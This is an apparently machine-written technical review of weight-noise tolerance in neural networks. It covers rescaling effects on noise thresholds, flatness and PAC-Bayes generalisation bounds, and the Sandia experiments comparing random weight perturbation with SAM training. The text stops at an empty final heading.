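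How much accuracy a network loses to weight noise also depends on its task. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer to tell two kinds of image apart. Among handwritten digits, the easy pair was 0 and 7, and the hard pair was 7 and 9. They trained 100 networks for each task from different random starts, then added uniform noise to the trained weights. The networks for the hard pair lost accuracy at lower noise levels, and the same happened with pictures of clothing.

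A likely reason is that similar images leave smaller margins. Weight size does not explain the result for digits, because the networks for the easy pair had smaller weights and still tolerated more absolute noise. For clothing, the networks for the easy pair had larger weights, which may have helped them. These were tiny networks with two possible answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ImageNet. The direction of the effect is still a reason not to compare a threshold measured on ten categories with one measured on 1,000.

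### The same function with another threshold

Even on the same task, a difference in absolute thresholds may reflect nothing more than the scale on which a network's weights are written. Take a network with two weights, a and b:

f(x) = b · max(0, a·x)

The rectifier, max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network with a = b = 1 and the network with a = 100 and b = 0.01 both output 1 for x = 1, and they give the same output as each other for every other x.

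Now add absolute noise with σ = 0.1 to both weights. The noise on a reaches the output multiplied by b, and the noise on b reaches it multiplied by a. At x = 1, the standard deviation of the output is therefore

√(a²σ² + b²σ² + σ⁴)

This is 0.14 for the first pair of weights and 10 for the second. The noise hardly affects the weight of 100, but it is ten times as large as the weight of 0.01, and the first layer multiplies that error by 100. In a test with absolute noise, one network would appear far more fragile than the other, although without noise they give the same output for every input.

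The example is a case of a general result that Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved for networks with rectifiers in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number c and dividing the weights out of it by c leaves every output unchanged, but it divides the curvature of the loss along the incoming weights by c² and multiplies the curvature along the outgoing weights by c². If both curvatures start at 1, setting c = 100 changes them to 0.0001 and 10,000. Dinh and colleagues showed that this rescaling can make any minimum of the loss look arbitrarily sharp, unless its curvature is zero in every direction. They were questioning the belief that flat minima predict accuracy on new data, but the result applies equally to noise thresholds, which depend on the same curvature.

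Batch normalisation makes the rescaling even easier. If someone multiplied all of ResNet-50's weights by ten and adjusted the stored statistics and the final biases to match, the network would give every image the same label as before. It would take ten times as much absolute noise to cause the same loss of accuracy, so the network's threshold would rise from 0.001 to 0.01, the same as ViT-B/16's. Alkhatib and colleagues do not report how large the five models' weights are, so readers cannot tell from their figures how much of the 20-fold range comes from weight size. They do not present the thresholds as a ranking, and they make a similar point about parameter distance using a model that multiplies its input by two weights.

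Davody, Adelani and colleagues (2020), in *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training*, added noise with the same standard deviation σ during training and testing, without scaling it to the size of the weights. With σ = 1, a small network for handwritten digits failed to train at all. After they added batch normalisation, it reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.2% without noise, and it did as well at σ = 2. They attribute this to the fact that rescaling the network's weights doesn't change its output. Training could therefore enlarge the weights until the noise is small beside them, which would also explain why training took about seven times as long when they raised σ from 1 to 10.

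### Scaling the noise to the weights

Noise proportional to each weight removes the difference between the two versions of f(x). At 10% noise, the output is ab multiplied by two random factors that do not depend on a or b, so the output's spread depends only on ab and is 0.14 for both pairs.

Most experimenters scale the noise to a whole layer or filter, which protects against fewer kinds of rescaling. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling a single neuron can still change measures of flatness. Suppose two hidden neurons each have an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, and both feed the same output. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 does not change the function, but the two outgoing weights are now 0.01 and 1. Noise at 10% of the larger weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 for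 both. The first neuron's signal multiplies its noise by 100, so the output again varies by about 10.

Scaling a change to the length of all the weights together is coarser still. In a second test, Alkhatib and colleagues flipped the signs of random weights in the first layer only, and kept the total change below 2% of the length of the whole weight list. ConvNeXt-T lost 81.9 points and ViT-B/16 lost 11.9, although the two had tied under Gaussian noise. The 2% limit allowed much more disturbance in some first layers than in others, with a flip probability of 50% in ConvNeXt-T, 15% in ViT-B/16 and 2% in ResNet-50.

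Relative noise can also give a very different picture of how tolerant trained networks are. Fagbohungbe and Qian (2020), in *Benchmarking Inference Performance of Deep Learning Models on Analog Devices*, set σ to a percentage of the standard deviation of each layer's weights and tested three ImageNet classifiers:

| Noise | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 93% | 89% |
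| 1% | 90% | 92% | 12% |
| 2% | 90% | 89% | 6% |
| 5% | 90% | 69% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 24% | 1% |

The clean accuracies are so high for these models that they probably count an answer as right when the correct label is among the model's top five guesses. Fagbohungbe and Qian attributed the order of the models to their number of parameters: 138 million in VGG16, 26 million in ResNet-50 and 2.3 million in ShuffleNet. A half-width ShuffleNet with the same number of layers also did worse than the full one at most noise levels, which supports this explanation.

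Batch normalisation may also explain the gap between the three models. Fagbohungbe and Qian treated its parameters as a layer and added noise to them too. These parameters include stored means and variances, whose sizes can differ greatly, so noise scaled to their overall spread can be much larger than the smallest values. VGG16 has only its 16 ordinary layers and none of these parameters. ShuffleNet's collapse at 1% may be due more to noise in its normalisation parameters than to noise in its other weights.

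When noise was added to one layer of ResNet-50 at a time, the loss of accuracy for each layer varied markedly with the random seed, though noise in later layers generally did less damage than noise in earlier ones. Identifying which layer is fragile therefore requires more than one draw of the noise.

### A network built to fail

These rescalings don't change the effect of noise proportional to each weight, but a designer can still manipulate that effect. *MIMOSANET* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) describes a way to add neurons to a trained network so that it computes the same function as before but fails when anyone alters it. The purpose was to stop thieves from disguising a stolen network by slightly changing its weights.

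They split a neuron into two, each computing a fraction of its original output, then solved linear equations for new outgoing weights that deliver the same total to the next layer. Many solutions exist, and they looked for ones in which the weights differ in size by a factor of around a million. Splitting makes the network fragile when a large positive contribution and a large negative one have to cancel almost exactly, but it is harmless when both contributions have the same sign. In a toy network with two added neurons, 1% noise made the variances of the two outputs about 80 and 90 times as large as in the original network.

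Szentannai and colleagues also added pairs of "deceptive" neurons. The two neurons in a pair have the same inputs and incoming weights, but their outgoing weights are equal and opposite, so their contributions cancel. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x) could be joined by two more that compute the same thing, with outgoing weights of 10,000 and −10,000. For x = 1, the output is still 1 + 10,000 − 10,000 = 1. If the noise on each weight is 0.01% of its size, the two large contributions each vary by about 1.4, independently of each other. Their sum varies by about 2, compared with 0.00014 for the original neuron alone.

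They tested the method on a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, which recognised handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. Noise of 5%, proportional to the weights, reduced the original network's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. After they added between 9 and 72 neurons, noise of less than 1% reduced accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing. These figures are averages of 25 measurements. According to their text, accuracy began to drop at a noise ratio of around 10⁻⁷, but the caption of their plot gives the same number as a percentage, which would be a hundred times smaller.

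Even the larger figure is close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers in which computers usually store weights. Converting such a network to 16-bit numbers, a routine way to save memory, would probably destroy its accuracy.

Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces cancellations this extreme, and Szentannai and colleagues tried the method only on small fully connected networks. But the example shows that however random weight noise is scaled, the threshold depends on the particular weights and not only on the function that the network computes. It also depends on the kind of noise, the test images and any repair made before the measurement.

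Anyone who has to store the weights or run them on imprecise hardware needs to know how much noise they tolerate, because a fragile set of weights will fail there. The thresholds of 0.02 for EfficientNet-B0 and 0.001 for ResNet-50 do not show which model has learned to recognise images more reliably. Whether noise tolerance predicts accuracy on new images has to be tested separately. Comparisons are safer between networks of the same architecture, trained on the same task in similar ways, when the experimenter reports σ alongside the typical weight size in each layer and treats the normalisation statistics the same way in every network.

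## Whether tolerance to noise predicts accuracy on new data

Many researchers believe that a network that tolerates weight noise will also generalise better, meaning it will do better on examples it has never seen. This is called the flatness hypothesis, because a tolerant network's loss rises little when its weights change. The generalisation gap is a network's error on new data minus its error on the training data.

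### Weights that need fewer bits

The argument for the hypothesis goes back to Hinton and van Camp (1993) and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997). It starts from the number of bits needed to write down the weights. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights between −1 and 1, and still fits its training data when all of them move by up to 0.1 in either direction. Each weight then needs only ten possible values, or about 3.3 bits, for a total of about 3,300 bits. If the weights can move by only 0.001, each needs 1,000 possible values, or about 10 bits, for a total of about 10,000 bits.

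If a network fits its training data, a short description is good evidence that it will also be accurate on new data, because few networks have short descriptions. At most 2^b networks can be described in b bits. A network with a true error rate of e labels m independent examples correctly with probability (1 − e)^m, so the chance that at least one of these networks with a true error rate of e or higher fits all the training data is at most 2^b(1 − e)^m. With 50,000 examples, a network that fits them all and takes 3,300 bits to describe almost certainly has a true error rate below 5%. For 10,000 bits, the bound rises to about 13%. These bounds hold only if the experimenter chooses the code for describing networks before seeing the data.

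Hinton and van Camp trained networks with four hidden units to minimise the squared error plus the description length of the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber searched for large connected regions of weights that gave similar outputs and low error. They also argued that a minimum should be equally flat for each weight, and that flatness alone does not guarantee a short description, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out.

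### How σ enters a guarantee

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the bits with noise. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before training, the experimenter picks reference weights w₀, such as zero. After training, the bound limits the average error of the network with Gaussian noise on its trained weights w:

noisy error on new data ≤ noisy training error + √[ (‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ]

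Here m is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The fraction containing σ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of noisy weights around w is from an equally wide distribution around w₀. When w₀ is zero, the divergence grows with ‖w‖²/σ². With ‖w‖ = 20 and 50,000 examples, the square root is about 0.45 at σ = 0.1 and 0.22 at σ = 0.2. Doubling the noise halves the second term, but this improves the guarantee only if the noisy training error stays low.

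For large networks, this simple form usually guarantees nothing. ResNet-18, for example, has about 11 million weights. With w₀ = 0 and 50,000 examples, the square root falls below 1 only if the noise is more than seven times as large as a typical weight. The most tolerant network that Merolla and colleagues tested withstood noise of about 0.8 times a typical weight.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained a useful bound by choosing the noise more carefully. They used the random starting weights as w₀ and gave each weight its own noise level. After ordinary training, they ran 200,000 more steps that adjusted the weights and noise levels to minimize the bound. The networks had up to 2.4 million weights and were trained on 55,000 images to distinguish the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9.

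The bounds were between 16% and 22%, while the noisy networks misclassified about 3% of new images. The bounds are loose, but they are below the 50% error rate of guessing. Dziugaite and Roy also trained one network on random labels. It memorised more than 99% of them but did no better than guessing on new images. It tolerated much less noise than a network of the same design trained on the true labels. Its KL divergence was about 201,000, compared with 5,100 for the other network, and its bound was above 100%.

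However, the bounds did not rank the successful networks correctly, so a valid bound can still be a poor guide to which network is best. The network with the lowest error before noise, 1.3%, had a bound of 20.1%, while another with an error of 1.8% had a bound of 16.1%.

### Ten thousand networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested the ranking directly by computing more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional image classifiers. The main set had 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01, so that a measure could not predict generalisation just by reflecting differences in training loss. Almost all the networks classified over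 99% of the training images correctly, which made the generalisation gap nearly equal to the error on new images.

Before measuring tolerance, the researchers folded batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights, since rescaling can otherwise distort the result. They then used binary search to find the σ that lowered training accuracy by ten percentage points, averaging the accuracy over several noise draws at each step and stopping when the loss was close to the target. The measure was 1/σ², which is large for a fragile network. Jiang and colleagues ran similar searches with noise proportional to each weight, and with a disturbance made as harmful as possible by gradient steps.

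To score a measure, Jiang and colleagues took every pair of networks and counted +1 if the network with the higher value also had the larger gap, and −1 if it had the smaller gap. The average is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the right order. But a measure can get a good τ without being informative. For example, one that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would have had a τ of 0.362. So they also computed τ within groups of three networks that differed in only one setting, averaged these values for each setting, and took the mean over the seven settings, which they call Ψ. The depth-only measure would have had a Ψ of 0.11.

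| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case disturbance, relative to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case disturbance, absolute | 0.399 | 0.406 |
| Gaussian noise, absolute | 0.303 | 0.346 |
| Gaussian noise, relative to each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Sum of squared layer lengths, after equalising the layers | 0.418 | 0.378 |
| Path norm (squared weights multiplied along each route through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
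| Length of the whole weight list | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | −0.434 |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that measures based on sharpness did best overall and that many based on the size of the weights failed. Their conclusion holds for sharpness measured with the worst-case disturbance, but sharpness measured with Gaussian noise did about as well as the two best size-based measures, though much better than the weakest. Its Ψ of 0.346 corresponds to about 67% of comparisons in the right order, against 76% for the best worst-case measure.

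The PAC-Bayes bound with w₀ = 0 had a Ψ of 0.360, hardly more than that of σ alone, so including the size of the weights added little. Ψ fell to 0.066 when w₀ was set to the starting weights, the choice that helped Dziugaite and Roy get a tight guarantee.

The averages also hide large differences between settings:

| Setting changed | Absolute Gaussian noise | Relative Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
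| Learning rate | 0.744 | 0.505 |
| Weight decay | 0.609 | 0.147 |
| Batch size | 0.501 | 0.490 |
| Optimiser | 0.346 | 0.186 |
| Depth | 0.200 | 0.896 |
| Width | 0.056 | 0.195 |
| Dropout | −0.033 | −0.215 |

Tolerance to noise predicted the effect of depth much better when the noise was scaled to the weights, but it predicted the effect of weight decay much worse. It failed most clearly for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. More dropout almost always reduced the generalisation gap, but tolerance to absolute noise was unrelated to that improvement, and greater tolerance to relative noise was weakly associated with a larger gap.

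Five repetitions on CIFAR-10 gave almost the same values, as did Gaussian noise on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. When training stopped earlier, at a loss of 0.1, the correlation weakened, and Ψ fell to 0.227 for absolute noise and 0.153 for relative noise.

Such a correlation may also have a common cause. For example, a higher learning rate could lead to flatter regions and, separately, to better generalisation. Jiang and colleagues tried to allow for this by testing how much a measure adds when some of the settings are already known. Knowing which of two networks tolerates more absolute Gaussian noise removed about 7% of the uncertainty over which had the smaller generalisation gap. When two of the settings were already known, it removed about 3% in the least favourable case.

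### Where the ranking breaks down

A measure can have a good average score even if it always fails under certain conditions. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked for those conditions in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They compared two training set-ups at a time, which differed in only one of learning rate, width, depth, number of training examples or data set. They trained each set-up with ten random seeds, so each comparison had 100 pairs of networks. They discarded comparisons in which the generalization gaps were too similar to tell apart, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons for width.

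One study tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks. For every measure, there was at least one kind of comparison in which it always picked the wrong network. The threshold for relative Gaussian noise, for example, predicted the effect of going from three layers to four fairly well but failed completely from four to five. Almost all the depth comparisons in which it failed came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

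This test is severe, because a measure can be right in 99% of comparisons and still fail. A measure that sometimes misleads may be useful as a rough guide, but a complete explanation of why networks generalise should not predict the wrong direction of change whenever a fifth layer is added. On average, the PAC-Bayes flatness measures did well in both studies. But Dziugaite and colleagues, unlike Jiang's study, found that measures based on weight size best predicted the effect of the learning rate. This may be partly because most of Jiang's networks used dropout and Dziugaite's did not.

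Both studies used fairly small convolutional networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) re-examined the question with newer networks. According to *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), 2023 work on a range of modern architectures and settings found that sharpness may not correlate strongly with generalisation. The learning rate may explain this. If it affects flatness and generalisation separately, the two will correlate only in settings where the learning rates that flatten the loss also improve accuracy.

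Later work has mostly tried either to limit the hypothesis or to find a better measure of flatness. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) trained networks on artificial two-class problems and made the boundary between the classes tighter. Sharpness increased even when the networks generalised perfectly. Some functions apparently need sharp solutions, so a difference in sharpness between two networks may reflect the functions they learned rather than how well they generalise. *Position* (2025) describes many generalisation measures as fragile.

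Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, accept that networks can generalise however large the trace of the Hessian is. Weak Gaussian noise in the weights raises the average loss in proportion to that trace, so a network can generalise even if such noise raises its loss a lot. They propose a different measure, a soft rank, which roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves. For example, if one network with three weights has curvatures of 99, 0 and 0 along its main directions and another has 33, 33 and 33, weak Gaussian noise raises the average loss equally in both, but the loss curves in one direction in the first and three in the second. They show that the soft rank captures the expected generalisation gap for very large data sets, provided that the network's confidence matches its accuracy and some further conditions hold.

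Experiments that change flatness deliberately also provide some evidence, which is stronger than a correlation. Ting Han, Linara Adilova and colleagues (2025) studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and begins to generalise only much later. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports that, in their experiments, steering networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation considerably. Steering them away from neural collapse, a tight clustering of each class's internal signals, caused no such delay. These results do not show that avoiding flat solutions prevents generalisation. They also do not show that a plain noise threshold predicts accuracy on new data, because the experiments used a measure of flatness that rescaling does not affect.

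A higher noise threshold predicts better accuracy on new data in some families of networks but not in others. Some forms of flatness may still help to explain generalisation, but this narrower question remains open in 2026.

### Surviving damage and generalising

A degradation curve on test images depends on both noise tolerance and generalisation, so the two are easy to confuse. The accuracy without noise shows how well the network generalises, and the drop from there as noise is added shows how well it tolerates noise. Jiang and colleagues could measure tolerance without new images, by adding noise to the weights and counting errors on the training set.

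A network can tolerate noise without being accurate on new data, or be accurate without tolerating noise. For example, a network that ignores its input and gives every image the same label can tolerate very large noise on most of its weights. It also has almost no generalisation gap, because it is equally bad on training images and new ones. By contrast, the cancelling neurons that Szentannai and colleagues added to a network left its clean accuracy unchanged but made it extremely sensitive to weight noise. The PAC-Bayes bound is compatible with both cases because it guarantees good performance only if the noisy training error is low and σ is large enough.

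Mordido, Henwood and colleagues (2022) note in *SAMSON* that existing methods for tolerating weight noise often lower clean accuracy (accuracy when no noise is added). They recommend clipping the weights to a narrow range only for networks that will run on noisy hardware. Clipping also came with lower clean accuracy in Merolla and colleagues' ImageNet test.

Mordido and colleagues designed a version of sharpness-aware minimisation to improve both tolerance to noisy weights and accuracy on new data. It scales the worst-case disturbance to the size of each weight and the range of weights in its layer. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 without noise from 74.4% to 78.2%, averaged over three runs. On CIFAR-10, the gain for a ResNet-34 was only 0.1 points, less than the spread between runs. Mordido and colleagues also report that the method increased tolerance to noisy weights.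 One training method can therefore improve both, but this does not show that greater tolerance caused the higher accuracy.

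## Training noise against test noise: the Sandia experiments of 2026

Murray and Edwards trained networks with weight noise but tested them by removing weights. Merolla and colleagues tested with Gaussian noise that they had not used in training. Jacobson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories used the same kind of noise in training and testing, and varied its strength separately in each. Engineers who train networks for analog chips usually try to match the noise they expect on the chip. The Sandia team asked whether training with stronger noise would work better than matching it, and whether SAM, which uses deliberately harmful disturbances, would work better than random noise.

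In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 passes (epochs) through the training images. They call the noise level σ_train in training and σ_test in testing, and scale both to the largest weight in each filter. If a filter's 576 weights follow a bell curve, the largest is a little over three times a typical one, so σ = 0.08 means noise of about a quarter of a typical weight. Each result is again an average over three trained networks and ten noise draws.

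Their printed formula multiplies the noise variance by the largest weight instead of by its square. The formula needs the square to match the text, which describes noise that is a fixed fraction of the weights and that rescaling cannot reduce.

### Random noise and worst-case disturbance

RWP lowers the average loss E[L(w + ε)] over Gaussian draws of ε, using one new draw for each batch of examples. SAM instead lowers the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights:

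max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the true maximum would take too long, so the program takes a single step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

ε = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

It then computes a second gradient at w + ε and uses that gradient to update w. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.1, the disturbance is (0.06, 0.08), and it raises the loss by about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Apart from the effect of curvature, a random disturbance of the same length is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

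The values of ρ and σ are not comparable, because ρ is the length of the whole disturbance and σ applies to each weight. In a network with 11 million weights, noise with σ = 0.001 has a total length of about 3.3, which is 11 times a ρ of 0.3.

Training with SAM takes about twice as long as ordinary training because each update needs two gradients and the second depends on the first. Researchers have often accepted the longer training time because SAM improved clean accuracy more than RWP did. Li and colleagues measured 77.2% for SAM and 76.8% for RWP with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They then added the gradient of the clean loss to each RWP update, and accuracy rose to 77.8%. The added gradient helps training converge, which allows stronger noise. This version of RWP also needs two gradients, but neither depends on the other, so two processors can compute them at the same time.

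### What training noise costs and gains

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-100 test images, in per cent. Each row is a level of training noise and each column a level of test noise.

| σ_train | σ_test = 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| 0.02 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 50.1 |
| 0.03 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 52.6 |
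| 0.05 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| 0.06 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 59.3 |
| 0.07 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| 0.08 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |

Training with the strongest noise lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points compared with training without noise. It also lowers accuracy by a point at σ_test = 0.02, but raises it by 14.8 points at 0.05 and 14.3 points at 0.07. By straight-line interpolation, the two networks do equally well at a σ_test of about 0.022, so this much training noise improves accuracy only if the weights will be noisier than that.

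Moderate training noise gives a much better tradeoff than σ_train = 0.08. With σ_train = 0.05, clean accuracy falls by 0.6 points, and accuracy at σ_test = 0.05 rises by 14.2 points, nearly as much as with σ_train = 0.08. The higher training noise helps mainly at σ_test = 0.07, where it adds another 4.8 points.

Training noise also makes the result more predictable. At σ_test = 0.03, training at any of the noise levels tried reduces the spread between noise draws from about three points to less than half a point. This may matter as much as the higher average to someone who has to use one particular chip. But at σ_test = 0.07, the spread stays at two to three points or more regardless of the training noise.

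Other experiments show that training noise need not lower clean accuracy. *Flat-LoRA* (2024) applied RWP while adapting CLIP ViT-B/32, an existing image model, to new tasks by low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. The model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 87.7% to 88.6%. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2024) reports that random multiplicative noise in training made classifiers better at recognising corrupted images without making them worse on clean ones. In the Sandia grid, too, the loss of clean accuracy is within the spread between trained networks at σ_train = 0.02 and becomes clear only at about 0.05. Training this network to tolerate strong noise lowered its clean accuracy by 2.3 points, but weaker training noise may not lower accuracy and may even raise it.

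### The case for more noise than the test will bring

Jacobson and colleagues give a theoretical reason for choosing σ_train above σ_test, based on a PAC-Bayes bound. For small noise levels with σ_train > σ_test, they prove that, with high probability,

average loss on new data at σ_test ≤ average training loss at σ_train + h(‖w‖² / σ_train²)

where h is a function that grows with the number in the brackets. The proof has two steps. If the trace of the Hessian is positive, the average loss on new data rises with σ, so the loss at σ_test is lower than the loss at σ_train. A known bound then limits the loss at σ_train. Raising σ_train increases the first term on the right and reduces the second, and nothing in the formula makes their sum smallest exactly where σ_train equals σ_test.

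The theorem makes stronger training noise plausible, but a lower limit on the loss does not guarantee a lower loss. The limit is also far too high to say much about a network of this size. For k weights and n training examples, h is approximately

√[ k · ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) / (4(n − 1)) ]

With 11 million weights, 50,000 examples and noise of a quarter of a typical weight, this comes to about 12.5. A network whose weights are all zero gives all 100 classes the same probability, so its loss is only ln 100, or about 4.6, and its h is close to zero. The bound is therefore lower for this untrained network than for any of the trained ones, and support for stronger training noise has to come from measurements.

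The next table compares matched noise with stronger training noise and adds results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. For CIFAR-100, the stronger noise is whichever level above σ_test worked best. For Tiny-ImageNet, it is always 0.08.

| σ_test | CIFAR-100, matched | CIFAR-100, stronger | Tiny-ImageNet, matched | Tiny-ImageNet, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.6% | 77.7% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
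| 0.03 | 75.8% | 76.3% | 60.1% | 62.2% |
| 0.04 | not tested | not tested | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| 0.05 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 48.5% | 54.3% |
| 0.07 | 59.4% | 61.4% | not tested | not tested |

On CIFAR-100, the difference at σ_test = 0.02 is 0.01 points before rounding. Five levels of training noise were above 0.02, and the best of five uncertain results will often beat a single one by chance. At σ_test = 0.07, only one stronger level was available, so this problem does not arise. The gain there is 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points if the noise draws were independent. The CIFAR-100 results therefore favour stronger training noise only weakly, although they clearly favour matched noise over none.

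The Tiny-ImageNet results are much stronger evidence. The gain grows steadily with the test noise and reaches 5.7 points at σ_test = 0.05, more than four times its standard error. The results also help to explain the gain. When the training and test noise were both 0.05, accuracy under noise was 78.8% on the training images and 48.5% on the test images. Raising the training noise to 0.08 lowered accuracy on the training images to 68.5% but raised it on the test images to 54.3%, as a regulariser would. Jacobson and colleagues did not test whether matched noise combined with stronger weight decay would do the same.

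Research at Heidelberg University suggests caution in applying this result elsewhere. In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to layer outputs and trained each network at the noise level used to test it. On CIFAR-10, this raised ResNet-18's midpoint noise level, the σ at which accuracy has fallen halfway to guessing, from 0.49 to 3.02. The midpoint for VGG-11, an older design without ResNet's shortcuts around layers, rose from 0.15 to 2.96. Training with noise therefore nearly erased a threefold difference between the two designs.

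*Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same team, varied training noise and test noise separately. Networks were typically most accurate when the two levels matched, and the team treats the matched result as the best that training with noise can achieve. They report that a small network trained at σ = 1.0 lost accuracy as the test noise moved away from that level. If it also lost accuracy under weaker noise, the Sandia theorem does not apply in that case, because its proof requires the loss to rise with σ. Jacobson and colleagues checked that requirement for their own networks and found that test error rose throughout the range they used.

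The two findings may be compatible, because the Heidelberg noise affects signals instead of weights. That noise has a fixed size, so a network can reduce its effect by making its signals larger. Training with stronger noise than the test has may then produce larger signals than the network needs, which does not help it generalise.

To handle uncertain noise, the Heidelberg team varied the noise level during training. For each image, the program draws a level from a bell curve with a mean of 0.45 times the expected level and a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 times that level. The root-mean-square noise level is therefore about 60% of the expected one, and about one image in twelve gets more noise than expected. On CIFAR-10, the networks were still about as accurate at the expected level as networks always trained at that level, and they did far better over the whole range of noise. For an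 expected level of 0.9, the area under the accuracy curve rose from 71% to 94% of the area under the matched results. A network can therefore learn to tolerate a given noise level without being trained at that level on every example, at least when the noise is in its signals.

*ABNAT* (2026) trains noisy Transformers, the networks behind current language models, to keep the attention patterns of the clean model. Transformers use attention to weigh the parts of an input against one another, and the paper reports that ordinary training with noise can give the right answers with different patterns. Keeping the clean patterns raised accuracy under noise by up to 11.3 points, and the benefit remained when training noise and chip noise differed.

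### SAM under weak and strong noise

At σ_test = 0.02, Jacobson and colleagues got their best result from SAM, even though the test noise is random and favours no direction, like the noise in RWP. A ResNet-18 trained with SAM at ρ = 0.3 reached 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.7% for the best RWP network. This difference is many times larger than its standard error.

Most of SAM's advantage under noise comes from its better clean accuracy. The SAM network scored 80.3% without noise and lost 1.2 points at σ_test = 0.02, while the RWP network scored 78.7% and lost 1.0. SAM lost slightly more accuracy but started 1.6 points higher. Jacobson and colleagues also attribute its advantage mainly to whatever makes SAM generalise well without noise.

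SAM's advantage over RWP shrank to about half a point at σ_test = 0.03, which is within the error, and then reversed. SAM's best accuracy was 66.5% at σ_test = 0.05 and 53.6% at 0.07, compared with 71.0% and 61.4% for RWP. Larger values of ρ lowered accuracy further. At σ_test = 0.07, a network trained with ρ = 0.8 scored 19.0%, compared with 47.1% for ordinary training.

The same reversal occurred in ResNets with 9 to 50 layers and in three wider networks. It also occurred when the test noise came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values than a Gaussian. At the highest level of Laplace noise tested, the best score was 68.0% after training with Gaussian noise and 68.3% after training with Laplace noise, so RWP's success did not depend on matching the exact shape of the test noise.

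### Tolerance peaks before accuracy does

Jacobson and colleagues also measured accuracy under noise as training went on. With ordinary training, clean accuracy on the test images rose until training converged, but accuracy at σ_test = 0.05 peaked in an earlier epoch and then gradually fell.

Their explanation is that the loss is naturally flat in the region training passes through first, and that later steps lead into a narrower valley. However, the noise is scaled to the largest weight in each filter, so accuracy would also fall if that weight grew faster than the others. Testing with noise scaled to the average weight could distinguish between the two explanations.

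Weak training noise did not prevent the decline. With strong training noise, accuracy under noise rose until training converged and then stayed level, even with further training. SAM only postponed the decline. As ρ increased to a critical value, the peak in accuracy under noise came later and was higher. Above that value, the peak came earlier and was lower.

The directions of the gradients may explain this. Under RWP, the gradient at the noisy weights gradually turned away from the gradient at the clean weights, and the two were nearly at right angles by the end of training. Under SAM, the angle between the two gradients widened early and then changed little. SAM's updates therefore still moved the weights partly in the direction of ordinary training, towards a solution with the same weakness.

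From each training run, Jacobson and colleagues kept the epoch with the highest accuracy under noise on the test images. Choosing on the test images makes all the scores somewhat too high. Accuracy under noise also peaks early in ordinary training, and the 56.2% in the table at σ_test = 0.05 comes from that peak, so a network trained to the end without noise would probably do worse. An engineer who follows the usual practice of stopping when clean accuracy is highest would miss the epoch that tolerates noise best.

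### Starting with no noise and raising it

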